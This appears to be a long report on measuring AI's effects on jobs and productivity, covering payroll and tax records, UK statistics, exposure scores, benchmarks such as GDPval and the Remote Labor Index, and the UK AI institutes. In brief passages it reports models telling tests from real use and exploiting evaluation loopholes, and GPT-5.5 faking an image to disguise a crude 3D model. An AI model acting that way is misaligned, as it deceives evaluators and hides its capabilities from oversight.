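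The lack of a gap among older workers is also weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it looks. When firms stop hiring but keep their existing staff, young people are hurt most, whatever the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that a hiring slowdown could affect exposed occupations in particular, because more of their workers start after university, but reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't need a degree.

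Payroll records from before ChatGPT show that the starting date of the data can change the conclusion. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. An analyst whose data began in mid-2020 might have blamed AI for the whole fall, but the first 13 points reversed the pandemic rise. The other 17 came after November 2022 and brought relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 levels.

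A national survey gives a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in ADP's records but by only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, so the payroll figures are good evidence of a change in white-collar hiring. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration. Part of it may come from changes the bureau made to its survey weights, but ADP's sample also has too many large firms and almost none with fewer than ten employees, which makes it a poor basis for a national total. Young people who would once have joined a large firm may have gone to small ones outside ADP's sample.

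Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career jobs in several of the exposed Danish occupations, but they could also see which workplaces had taken up chatbots. The share of early-career workers did not fall any faster at workplaces that encouraged them. The confidence interval allowed a fall of at most a third of a percentage point, and about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots:

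largest fall that adoption could explain = 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so adoption could explain less than a quarter of it.

Both studies could still be right. A firm that expects AI to do junior work may stop hiring juniors before adopting it. That would widen the gap between occupations in the American data without creating one between Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots and those that don't. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since. Denmark's data are better for finding causes, while ADP's show change sooner.

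### Half a million British employees

Testing bodies that want to know whether AI is raising productivity will usually start from an official count of workers, and in Britain that count has recently depended heavily on the source. In August 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Mihir Sharma reported in *AI is boosting UK productivity, but it's coming at a cost* that tax records showed 133,000 fewer people in work, while official statistics showed 377,000 more. The figures come from a London School of Economics study, *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and van Reenen, 2026), and count employees, not everyone in work, from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026. The contrast between tax records and "official statistics" is also misleading, because the Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes both series.

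The rise of 377,000 comes from the Labour Force Survey, which samples people aged 16 or over in British households. The ONS's deputy chief economist explains that it covers employees, the self-employed, the unemployed and people who aren't looking for work (Heys, 2025, in *Productivity*). The fall of 133,000 comes from Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which employers send to the tax authority, HMRC, when they pay their staff. These leave out the self-employed, whose tax returns are annual and arrive late. But as the think tank Resolution Foundation (2026) points out, they cover almost every employee and aren't affected when fewer people answer surveys.

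The ONS suspended the household survey in October 2023 after response rates fell. Resolution Foundation's *Measuring up* (2024) found that in early 2024 the survey showed only 43,000 more people in work than before the pandemic, when other sources suggested more than a million. The ONS then enlarged the sample, paid people to respond and brought back face-to-face interviews.

These repairs created a new problem. If 30 million people have jobs throughout, but employed people are less likely to answer, the survey might find only 29.2 million. If the ONS then persuades more of them to respond and the survey finds 29.6 million, employment appears to have risen by 400,000, although the number of people with jobs has not changed. The ONS warns in *Productivity flash estimate and overview, UK* (2026) that recent employment growth in the survey is probably too high for a time and productivity growth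 too low.

Productivity here means output per worker, so its growth depends directly on the count:

growth in output per worker = (1 + growth in output) ÷ (1 + growth in workers) − 1

Du, in *The boom in the denominator*, gives the growth in output from the London study as 2.1%, whichever count is used for workers. The rest follows:

| 2024 Q3 to 2026 Q1 | Household survey | Tax records |
|---|---|---|
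| Change in employees | +377,000 | −133,000 |
| Growth in workers, including the self-employed | +1.8% | −0.3% |
| Growth in output | +2.1% | +2.1% |
| Growth in output per worker | +0.3% | +2.4% |

An economist would find almost no productivity growth using the survey, but a recovery using tax records. In an August update that added one more quarter, Barbas and colleagues put growth at 0.3% using the survey and 2.8% using tax records. They attribute the difference to sampling problems in the survey, though differences in coverage could in principle explain some of it.

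Output-per-hour figures based on tax records still depend on the household survey, because PAYE has no data on hours actually worked. To produce them, the ONS multiplied the tax-record headcount by average hours from the survey. In May 2026 the ONS put too few staff on the survey's telephone interviews. It estimates that without this mistake, annual growth in output per hour would have been 0.6% instead of 0.7%, even in the version based on tax records. HMRC has also dropped a plan to make employers report detailed hours, according to Du. For the year to the second quarter of 2026, an analyst could have reported anything from a fall of 0.2% (output per hour, household survey) to a rise of 1.4% (output per worker, tax records).

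On 17 November 2026 the ONS replaced its headline productivity measure, which was based on tax records, with one that combines several sources and estimates hours worked from people's usual hours, leave and sickness. By the new measure, output per worker in the third quarter was 5.6% above its 2019 average, close to the 5.5% from tax records and well above the survey's 2.6%. The new measure uses tax records to estimate the latest quarter's employee jobs, so the first two figures are not wholly independent. The ONS is still investigating why the survey has recently shown faster growth in the number of employees.

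Even the right count would not show that AI had raised productivity. Sharma writes that the London economists suspect an early effect of AI, but neither headcount identifies the firms that use it. Du suggests another possibility, that weak firms are closing and stronger ones are taking on their staff. If 100 people at one café produce £20,000 each a year and 100 at another produce £40,000 each, the average is £30,000. If the first café closes and the second hires all its staff, who then produce £40,000 each, the average rises to £40,000, though neither café has improved. To separate this from the effect of AI, researchers would need records that follow individual firms and include their use of AI.

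### What happened when the Census Bureau changed its question

Asking firms whether they use AI would supply some of that information, but the answer depends on the wording. Under the Census Bureau's old question, which asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to about 10% in the autumn of 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that the share reached 17% almost as soon as the bureau widened the question that November.

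Most of that jump must have come from the change in wording. Under the old question, the share had been growing by about 0.3 percentage points a month, so two months of growth at that rate would explain less than one of the seven points. A firm that used AI to write advertisements but not to make its products could truthfully answer "no" in September and "yes" in December.

Survey researchers can measure such a break by giving the old wording to a random half of the sample and the new wording to the rest. If 10% of the first half and 17% of the second answer "yes" in the same two weeks, the wording accounts for seven points, give or take sampling error. The Census Bureau contacts about 200,000 firms every two weeks, which is plenty for this comparison. The result would still be a poor guide to the wording's effect in 2023, when firms may have used AI for a different mix of work.

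A Census economist who spoke to Ramp opposed the new wording because the bureau would lose its record of how AI use grew between 2023 and 2025. Ramp supported the change, and the new question is clearly better for measuring AI use in offices. But a worse question can measure a trend better if it is asked consistently, and the bureau can't go back to 2023 to ask firms the new one.

### What hiring engineers would not supply

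A testing institute could hire people who know all these methods and still be unable to carry out either employment study, because it would first need permission to use the records. Humlum and Vestergaard worked through a partnership with Statistics Denmark. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a data-use agreement with ADP that bars them from publishing the underlying records and lets the company review the paper for confidential information. ADP also helps fund their laboratory. Their position resembles METR's with OpenAI, though ADP's right of review is narrower than the approval METR needed.

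Permission to use records doesn't always include permission to link them. ADP hides the identities of the firms in its data, so the researchers can't add information about which ones adopted AI. Instead, they compared states by their use of Claude and found that employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell more sharply in the states that used it most. This may reflect AI use, but those states also differ in many other ways. In Denmark, records on individual workers can be linked through a common identity number, and the statistics office can remove names and other direct identifiers before researchers see the data.

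Linkage can also help statisticians find out who isn't answering surveys. The ONS is studying whether it can match PAYE records to people in its household survey. If tax records show that 80% of the people sampled have jobs, but only 70% of those who respond do, the survey underrepresents employed people, and statisticians can adjust its weights. Britain's AIEI also has plans to link data. Software engineers can build a secure system for this work, but putting tax records in it requires legal authority that they can't give themselves.

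Baselines are a harder problem, because no one can collect them later. Administrative records help, since governments and payroll companies were already keeping them for other reasons. Humlum and Vestergaard ran their first survey a year after ChatGPT appeared and could still examine what their respondents had earned before then. A testing institute that gained access to payroll records tomorrow could do the same.

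Measuring a whole society requires observations from before people relied on AI, which can't be recovered if nobody recorded them. Researchers need them to learn whether managers overrule AI advice less often than they used to overrule their own staff, or whether pupils have become worse at writing without help. Asking people to remember is a poor substitute, as METR found when developers misjudged how long their recent work had taken. Even the Danish survey didn't record when each person began using chatbots, so the researchers had to use the release of ChatGPT as everyone's starting date.

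Repeated measurement takes years, whatever the budget. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the American gap in August 2025, it was a surprising result from one period. It became more convincing because it kept widening after interest rates had stopped rising, which a single survey could not have shown. The researchers now update their main figures every month. An institute that starts a panel in 2027 will have its first five-year comparison in 2032 only if ministers keep paying for it and its staff keep the questions comparable.

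Once someone has secured the data, engineers would still be useful to such a project, because how the data is prepared can affect the conclusion. About 30% of ADP's sample lacks a job title, and someone has to match the remaining titles to occupations and exposure scores. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved these steps, the simple comparison barely changed, but the estimates comparing workers within the same firm changed more.

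### What statistical teams don't know about AI

Economists often treat AI use as a yes-or-no variable. At Danish workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use, provide a company chatbot or offer training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work at least once, but only 7% used one daily. The researchers therefore looked separately at daily users. They also asked which chatbots people used, but a product's name gives little information about the model behind it, because developers replace the model while keeping the name.

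The models improved greatly during the study period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite software-engineering tests on which AI scores rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. A Danish developer who used a chatbot in early 2023 and one who started in late 2024 both count as adopters, although the second had a far more capable tool. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated effects separately for each year, which helps, but an average for 2024 still mixes strong models with weak ones. Model testers could date the main jumps in capability, so that economists know when to look for a change and in which occupations.

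The meaning of "using AI" has also changed. In 2024 it was reasonable for surveys to ask about chatbots. By late 2025 many of METR's developers were unwilling to work without agents that could carry out whole tasks, so a finding that chatbots had little effect on pay in 2024 may not predict the effect of agents well. Questionnaires also have trouble detecting AI built into other software. If an update makes an accounting program sort invoices with a language model, the manager who answers the Census survey may not know that the firm uses AI.

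Data from AI companies have already improved one of the employment studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to distinguish jobs that AI does from jobs that it helps with. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in use that Claude classified as automation. Growth was not similarly lower with use that helped people do the work themselves. The researchers call this their most direct evidence of how AI might be affecting young workers. It depends on a language model's labels and on how one company's customers use its product, which testers are well placed to check.

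Official figures also arrive slowly. Humlum and Vestergaard's March 2026 paper used pay records that ended 15 months earlier and data on firms' finances that ended in 2022. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues published payroll figures for that June, but the national survey data they used for comparison ended in 2024. A private payroll company can supply data much faster, but only about its own customers.

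Testers can't make a tax authority release its records sooner, but they could help statisticians choose questions before a technology spreads. The Census Bureau's original question left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Language model testers could have told the bureau in 2023 that drafting was one of the things the models did best. By the time the bureau widened the question, it had missed much of the early spread of AI through offices.

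## Can test results stand in for social measurement?

Testers can avoid delays like the Census Bureau's because they can test a model before anyone has used it at work. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI argue for measuring AI's economic importance this way. They call adoption rates, usage patterns and GDP growth lagging indicators, because inventions such as electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy. Test results also concern one known model, whereas a fall in employment might come from AI, interest rates or something else.

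Test scores could stand in for social measurement if a stable rule linked the two: if, say, ten more points on some test always meant 1% fewer junior jobs two years later. Testers could then predict a new model's effect on the day of its release, without sampling frames, panels or tax records. Doctors rely on a similar link when they treat high blood pressure to prevent strokes, and they can do so because researchers spent decades measuring both in the same people. For AI, someone would likewise have to measure both scores and outcomes before anyone could trust the rule, and keep checking it as the models changed.

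Scores could still be useful without such a rule. A test might set a bound on what AI can do, or rank occupations so that economists know where to look first. Forecasting the size of an effect is much harder. Even if scores ranked every occupation correctly, a forecast of job losses based on them could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### How to build an exposure score

Eloundou and colleagues produced the most influential exposure scores in 2023, using GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in O*NET. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi rebuilt the scores with newer models. Their procedure has three main steps:

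1. Take an occupation's list of tasks from O*NET.
2. Have language models judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes, at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could do this on its own, and 0 if it could not. If the system would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images, the task scores δ (delta), which both teams set at 0.5.
3. Average the ratings, weighting each task by its share of working time.

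Here is the calculation for an invented job, an assistant at a letting agency:

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Share × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to tenants | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Updating the agency's own database | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Showing people round flats | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure score | | | 0.45 |

Mouchel and colleagues count workers as exposed if their occupation scores above 0.5, so this assistant is not exposed. If δ were 1, the score would be 0.60 and she would count as exposed, although neither her job nor AI had changed. δ is the weight given to a speed-up that depends on software nobody has built yet, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle what that weight should be. With the 2023 ratings, 5.5 million American workers are exposed when δ is 0, 36.2 million when it is 0.5 and 74.1 million when it is 1.

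The newer ratings also changed some occupations' scores substantially. Seven models read recent news and research about each task and had to rate it by whichever part took the most time. Mouchel and colleagues then fitted one version of the index to records of how people use Claude. In that version, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and that for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers who count as exposed fell from 4.7% to 0.5%, which would matter to a government using the scores to decide whom to retrain. However, 92% of the tasks had no recorded use, so the fitting procedure gave about half the weight to the most cautious of the seven models.

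Because the models, instructions and evidence all changed between the two sets of ratings, the differences don't measure progress in AI. But they suggest that an old score is a poor guide to a particular job. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such scores quickly become less valid, yet economists were still using the 2023 ratings in 2026.

### Do the scores predict who uses AI?

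The 2023 ratings were fairly good at identifying tasks that people would not use AI for. GPT-4 rated about 45% of O*NET tasks as infeasible, and Anthropic reports that those tasks account for only 3% of Claude use.

Mouchel and colleagues tested how well various scores separated tasks with recorded Claude use from those without, among 1,863 feasible tasks. In pairs with one task of each kind, the used task had the higher 2023 rating about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. With the newer ratings, the figure was between 64% and 67%.

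Comparisons of whole occupations look better, but the best-known one is partly circular. The 2023 scores correlate at 0.64 with Anthropic's measure of how much of each occupation's work people do with Claude. Anthropic counts a task in that measure only if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings, so the two would correlate somewhat even if the ratings were poor.

A survey gives a more independent check. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compared a statistically corrected exposure score with the AI use that workers in 333 occupations reported in a 2024 survey. The rank correlation was 0.28, so exposure accounts for about 8% of the variation in how the occupations rank (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The relationship is real but weak, and a ministry that surveyed only the most exposed occupations would miss a lot of AI use in other occupations.

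*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that, among 5,762 workers, those in more exposed occupations were more likely to report using AI. Some of this relationship may have little to do with AI, because exposure also reflected how digital their work was in general. Exposure still had some predictive power after the analysis accounted for other digital tools. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between two common exposure scores, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both could be measuring desk work.

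The scores are also a poor guide to how much people use AI. Under the 2023 ratings, 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations were feasible, while Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude covered 33%. Total coverage must be higher, because people also use other companies' models. But Anthropic also mentions legal constraints, missing software and the need for a person to check the output, which are not part of a feasibility rating.

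### Do they predict what happens to jobs?

Anthropic studied employment using a measure of exposure that counts a feasible task only if people also use Claude for it at work. It compared the most exposed quarter of American workers with the 30% who had no exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had not changed detectably since ChatGPT's release, though the comparison could have detected a change of about one percentage point. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations was about 14% lower than in 2022. That result is barely statistically significant, but it fits the decline in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records.

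Those economists found their gap by sorting occupations by exposure score, and a comparison of all young workers might have hidden it. This is a good reason to use scores to decide where to look. But the scores did not predict how large the gap would be, or that it would appear among young workers and not older ones in the same occupations.

As in the payroll records, the pandemic can distort AI's apparent effect on jobs. In *Partial Identification*, employment in exposed occupations seems to fall after 2022 when all years are included. Without 2020 and 2021, when remote work had raised employment in those occupations, the estimate is 0.042 with a standard error of 0.114, indistinguishable from zero. An analyst who used the full period to estimate how many jobs are lost per point of exposure would include the pandemic's effect in that estimate.

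Earlier forecasts of this kind are not encouraging either. Anthropic cites a prominent attempt to rate how easily employers could move jobs abroad, which found about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. The ratings may have been right that the work could move, but they did not measure whether moving it would be profitable for employers.

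### Doctors with a model, and the model alone

Exposure scores rely on someone's judgement of what AI could do. Testers can also run the model on the work itself, but its results can be far from those of the people using it. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), doctors took a test of diagnostic reasoning with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A tester who knew only the model's score and doctors' unaided score might have forecast a gain of up to 18 points, rather than the two-point gain in the trial.

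*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI system was better than the person, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the system alone. When the person was better, adding AI raised performance by 0.46.

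A test of the model alone can overstate its benefit, because people sometimes overrule a model that is right. It can also understate the benefit, because a model that does worse than people may still catch some of their mistakes. A tester might reasonably dismiss a model that scored below every doctor, and so miss this benefit.

These models are old. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and most of the 106 experiments used even weaker systems. Current models would probably do better on the same cases, but it isn't clear how that would affect the gap. It might shrink if doctors learned to trust a model that is nearly always right, but if they kept overruling it as often as before, the gap would grow with every improvement in the model.

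Another difficulty is that a test question lists the symptoms, while a patient may leave out an important one. The format of the test can also change the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes to format part of health chatbots' apparent failure at triage, which is deciding how urgently someone needs care. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how well patients would follow the advice.

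Simulated patients would be cheaper than real ones. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes simulated users as one instrument for evaluating AI, alongside data from real deployments. The doctors' trial could be used to test a simulator. Simulated doctors should gain about two points from GPT-4, as the real doctors did; if they gained 18, the simulator would only be repeating the model's own score. A simulator that passed might still be inaccurate for patients or for a newer model, so it would have to be checked regularly against new trials with people.

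### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

Two tests come closer to ordinary paid work than most. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks that experienced professionals wrote based on their own jobs. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists mostly of projects that freelancers had already completed. In both, human experts compare the model's work with a professional's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
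|---|---|---|
| Contents | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, video, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's |
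| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

OpenAI published the first of these scores, and the Center for AI Safety published the second in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best on the Remote Labor Index, with 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the score as 16.1% and dates the results to July. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. OpenAI left GDPval out of the results on its September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

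An economist who knew only the model's GDPval score might expect AI to take over most office work soon, while one who knew only the same model's other score might expect little change for years.

The length of the work probably isn't the main reason for the difference. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. METR's time horizon therefore fits this kind of work badly, because it relies on longer tasks being harder.

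The type of work seems to matter more. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia because evaluators must be able to judge the output by looking or listening. Models are generally weaker at such work than at writing and research, which make up most of GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues, who built the index, left out back-end programming, which models are good at, because their evaluators could not easily assess it. GDPval leaves out work that needs proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people.

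The standard of success also differs. In the Remote Labor Index, one serious flaw can make an otherwise good animation unacceptable to a client. GDPval's experts choose which of two versions they prefer, and two experts judging the same pair agree 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index reports agreement above 94%, but chance alone could produce a figure that high. Its best model passes only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of them at random would agree about 95% of the time.

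The rise in Remote Labor Index scores from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better test conditions as well as better models. Brand and Burnham say that models in the first round had one hour per project and little relevant software, but by July 2026 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. Improving the conditions is right for a tester who wants to know what the best current system can do. Measuring the trend in model ability would also require running an old model under the new conditions.

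An attempt to automate the grading separated ranking from size unusually clearly. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two new models:

| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 against the human results. But the adjustment that gave the right level for old models gave a level two to three times too high for new ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. Any rule linking scores to jobs could fail in the same way, because new models may differ from those used to calibrate it.

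### From a finished task to a finished job

Even if a model scored perfectly on either test, a forecaster would need to know much more to predict its effect on employment. Brand and Burnham expect that high-scoring models would change how people do digital jobs, with workers spending more time delegating and checking, but would not automate the jobs from end to end. Both tests give the model one complete set of instructions, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

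Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional could save by trying the model first and doing the work by hand if the result was poor. In a simplified version with one attempt:

expected time = time to check + chance of failure × time by hand

Suppose a model succeeds 85% of the time on a task that takes a professional seven hours, and the professional checks each output and redoes the failures. If checking takes one hour, the average time per task is 1 + 0.15 × 7, or about two hours. If checking takes four hours, the average is about five. The test score is the same in both cases, but the time saved is more than twice as large in the first. GDPval's graders needed over an hour for each comparison. The calculation also assumes that the professional notices every failure.

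Neither test is a random sample of work, so a statistician could not simply multiply the score by the country's wage bill. GDPval selects occupations by total wages, then takes the same number of tasks from each (five in the set behind its headline results). Survey weights could correct for the size of each occupation, but they could not supply scores for the physical and interactive work the test leaves out.

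### Before release and after

Tests are most convincing as evidence that a model can do something. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the best result testers have found is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Failures on tests are also becoming harder to interpret. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues say that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early or leave society vulnerable if they wait for conclusive data. Tests could ease this dilemma by providing early evidence, but only if the model behaves the same way after release.

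Several position papers from 2026 argue that better model tests would not be enough. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. None scored whether an answer helped the user check it, for instance by showing how uncertain it was. Such a score might have been informative about the doctors using GPT-4, who had to decide when to believe it.

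Mondal and Bhardwaj describe 28 cases in which good test results did not lead to useful results for people. One is a widely used system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had strong results in internal validation, but it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. This system and several others on the list are older than generative AI. The cases show that good scores can mislead in many fields, but a list of failures can't show how often this happens.

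They propose measuring what they call utility, the change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using AI − capability before

This puts the person at the centre of the evaluation, but the result depends on which baseline is subtracted. Suppose a junior programmer scores 50 on a test of unaided programming, uses AI for a year, and then scores 60. The formula gives a gain of 10, but if she would have reached 65 through ordinary practice, AI has lowered her score by five points. Mondal and Bhardwaj call utility a counterfactual change, but they also allow a comparison with the person's unassisted capability at the same date. After a year of use, that unassisted score already includes any damage to her skills. Estimating the 65 requires data on similar programmers who did not use AI, and finding such a comparison group is a common problem in econometrics.

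Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, would begin by asking the people affected what matters to them. Their example is a railway operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. Staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether they will be blamed for its mistakes. Recruiters short of time might also pick whoever is at the top of the list. Testing the ranking's accuracy would not reveal this, but the operator could record how often recruiters chose lower-ranked candidates.

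AI's capabilities don't set an upper limit on its social effects either. Mouchel and colleagues found Claude use in 304 tasks that their fitted index rated as unexposed, nearly a quarter of all the tasks with recorded use. Many of these tasks included some drafting, though AI could not speed up the work much overall. Employers can also react to a capability that doesn't exist yet, as when a firm stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work. Testing the model could show that the firm had misjudged it, but finding out how many people had missed out on jobs would require employment records or a survey of firms.

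## How do today's institutions staff and divide the work?

In Britain, the AI Economics Institute (AIEI), which the government launched in June 2026, is now mainly responsible for finding out how employers are reacting to AI. AISI did some of this work earlier that year and still studies other ways AI affects people. Anthropic, by contrast, has put its red-teamers and economists in one organisation.

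### How labour-market research left AISI

In 2025 AISI set up a Societal Resilience team with four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical services such as energy grids, emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The labour market was not one of them. The team also funded outside researchers through a grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, so it could use expertise it did not have on staff.

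In January 2025, the Pissarides Review, a three-year research programme hosted by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), recommended creating a government unit devoted to work (IFOW, *Building government capacity for the future of work*, 2026). The government followed this advice a year later, announcing an AI and the Future of Work Unit that would monitor AI's economic effects and advise on when new policies were needed, with support from a panel of business and trade-union experts (Markson, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, 2026). The same day, the UK government's evidence review, *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), acknowledged that the evidence did not clearly answer many of the questions that mattered most for policy. Part of the unit's job was to fill this gap by getting better access to data.

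The unit had a research arm at the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI called its pilot trial of four workplace tasks an early output of that arm. AISI had its own economic adviser, Rado Shopov, but it also worked with six outside organisations.

Members of the House of Lords soon asked about this arrangement. On 25 February, according to Hansard's *AI* (2026), Lord Pitkeathley asked how the government would speed up AISI's research into economic threats from a changing labour market. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether AISI had the expertise and dedicated resources to assess such risks. Replying for the government, Lord Leong called the Future of Work Unit the government's centre of expertise on jobs and said AISI was "well placed to work with this unit", but he did not say whether AISI had the expertise itself.

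Three weeks later the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced plans for a separate institute to monitor AI's effect on productivity and jobs, as LBC's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to ‘come to the UK’* reports. The institute, AIEI, opened on 8 June as a joint organisation of the Treasury and the science department. It took over the Future of Work Unit and its research programme. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund.

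The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) states that AIEI follows the model of AISI, a specialist institute inside government with enough autonomy to recruit leading researchers and work quickly. Ministers copied AISI's structure but appointed an economist as chair and gave the Treasury partial control. They did not cite a lack of skill at AISI as a reason for creating a separate institute. An equally plausible explanation is that the Treasury wanted a say in research on productivity, which affects its tax revenue.

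AIEI's position became less clear within two months. In July the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office but did not mention AIEI. At the time, the science department was still advertising for AIEI's first director, with a closing date of 3 August. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Departures would be especially awkward for a new institute trying to start surveys that it must repeat in the same way for years.

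### What each institute covers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was still recruiting for societal research after AIEI opened. Its *Research Engineer* advertisement, which closed on 21 June, was for a Societal Impacts team that studies how AI enables crime, undermines trust in information, harms psychological wellbeing and helps people manipulate others. One suggested project was an experiment in which several people and AI systems talk and play a game together. The advertisement does not list jobs or wages among the team's research topics.

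The AI Economics Institute (AIEI) covers productivity, labour markets, firms and trade. The UK government's prospectus for it, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), says that current estimates rely heavily on exposure scores and that a fuller picture requires evidence of how firms actually use AI. AIEI plans to collect that evidence, build a regular set of indicators, and help the Office for National Statistics measure things that AI makes harder to count, such as improvements in service quality.

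The two institutes' work still overlaps. AISI's Societal Resilience team had said it would identify which sectors, tasks and groups of users were using advanced AI, and AIEI's prospectus includes the question of how adoption varies across firms, sectors and regions. Both need to know how common AI use is in a population, and one survey could serve them both. For example, AISI could add a few questions to an AIEI survey of employers, asking which AI decisions their staff no longer check. The government has told AIEI's director to complement AISI's work and not duplicate it.

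AIEI also plans to work with AISI, the Bank of England and others on scenarios for the economy. A simple calculation shows what each side could contribute:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = (labour per unit after ÷ labour per unit before) × (output after ÷ output before)

Suppose AI halves the labour needed to translate a page, and translation becomes cheaper. Employment falls by a quarter if customers order 50% more pages (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75), but rises by a quarter if they order 150% more (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25). Model testers can help estimate how much labour AI could save, though they also need to know how translators use it. Estimating how many more pages customers will order requires evidence about customers. According to the prospectus, existing economic models often rest on untested assumptions of this kind, and their results can change greatly when the assumptions do.

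The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a team that uses technical knowledge of AI's likely path to help governments prepare, according to its 2025 job advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. AIEI could use a forecast of that path as the starting point for its scenarios.

Neither institute has listed people's influence over companies and governments as a priority. AIEI will study how AI changes the division of income between workers and owners of capital, which relates to one of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues proposed. AISI's work on overreliance is relevant too, since people who can't manage without a system may find it hard to overrule it. But a minister could not expect either programme to report regularly on whether company boards or public officials were still making their own decisions.

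### Linking company data with tax records

AIEI's most ambitious plan is to combine data that different organisations hold. An AI company can see what its customers do with a model, but not whether they then hire fewer people. HMRC, the tax authority, knows how many people a firm employs and what it pays them, but not whether the firm uses AI.

When AIEI launched, more than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, had promised it data. AIEI also inherited a data agreement with LinkedIn from the Future of Work Unit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a joint statement agreeing to share insights about AI use in Britain. The statement does not name any dataset they must hand over. Its only deadline was for the government to set up a working group with the four companies by the end of June.

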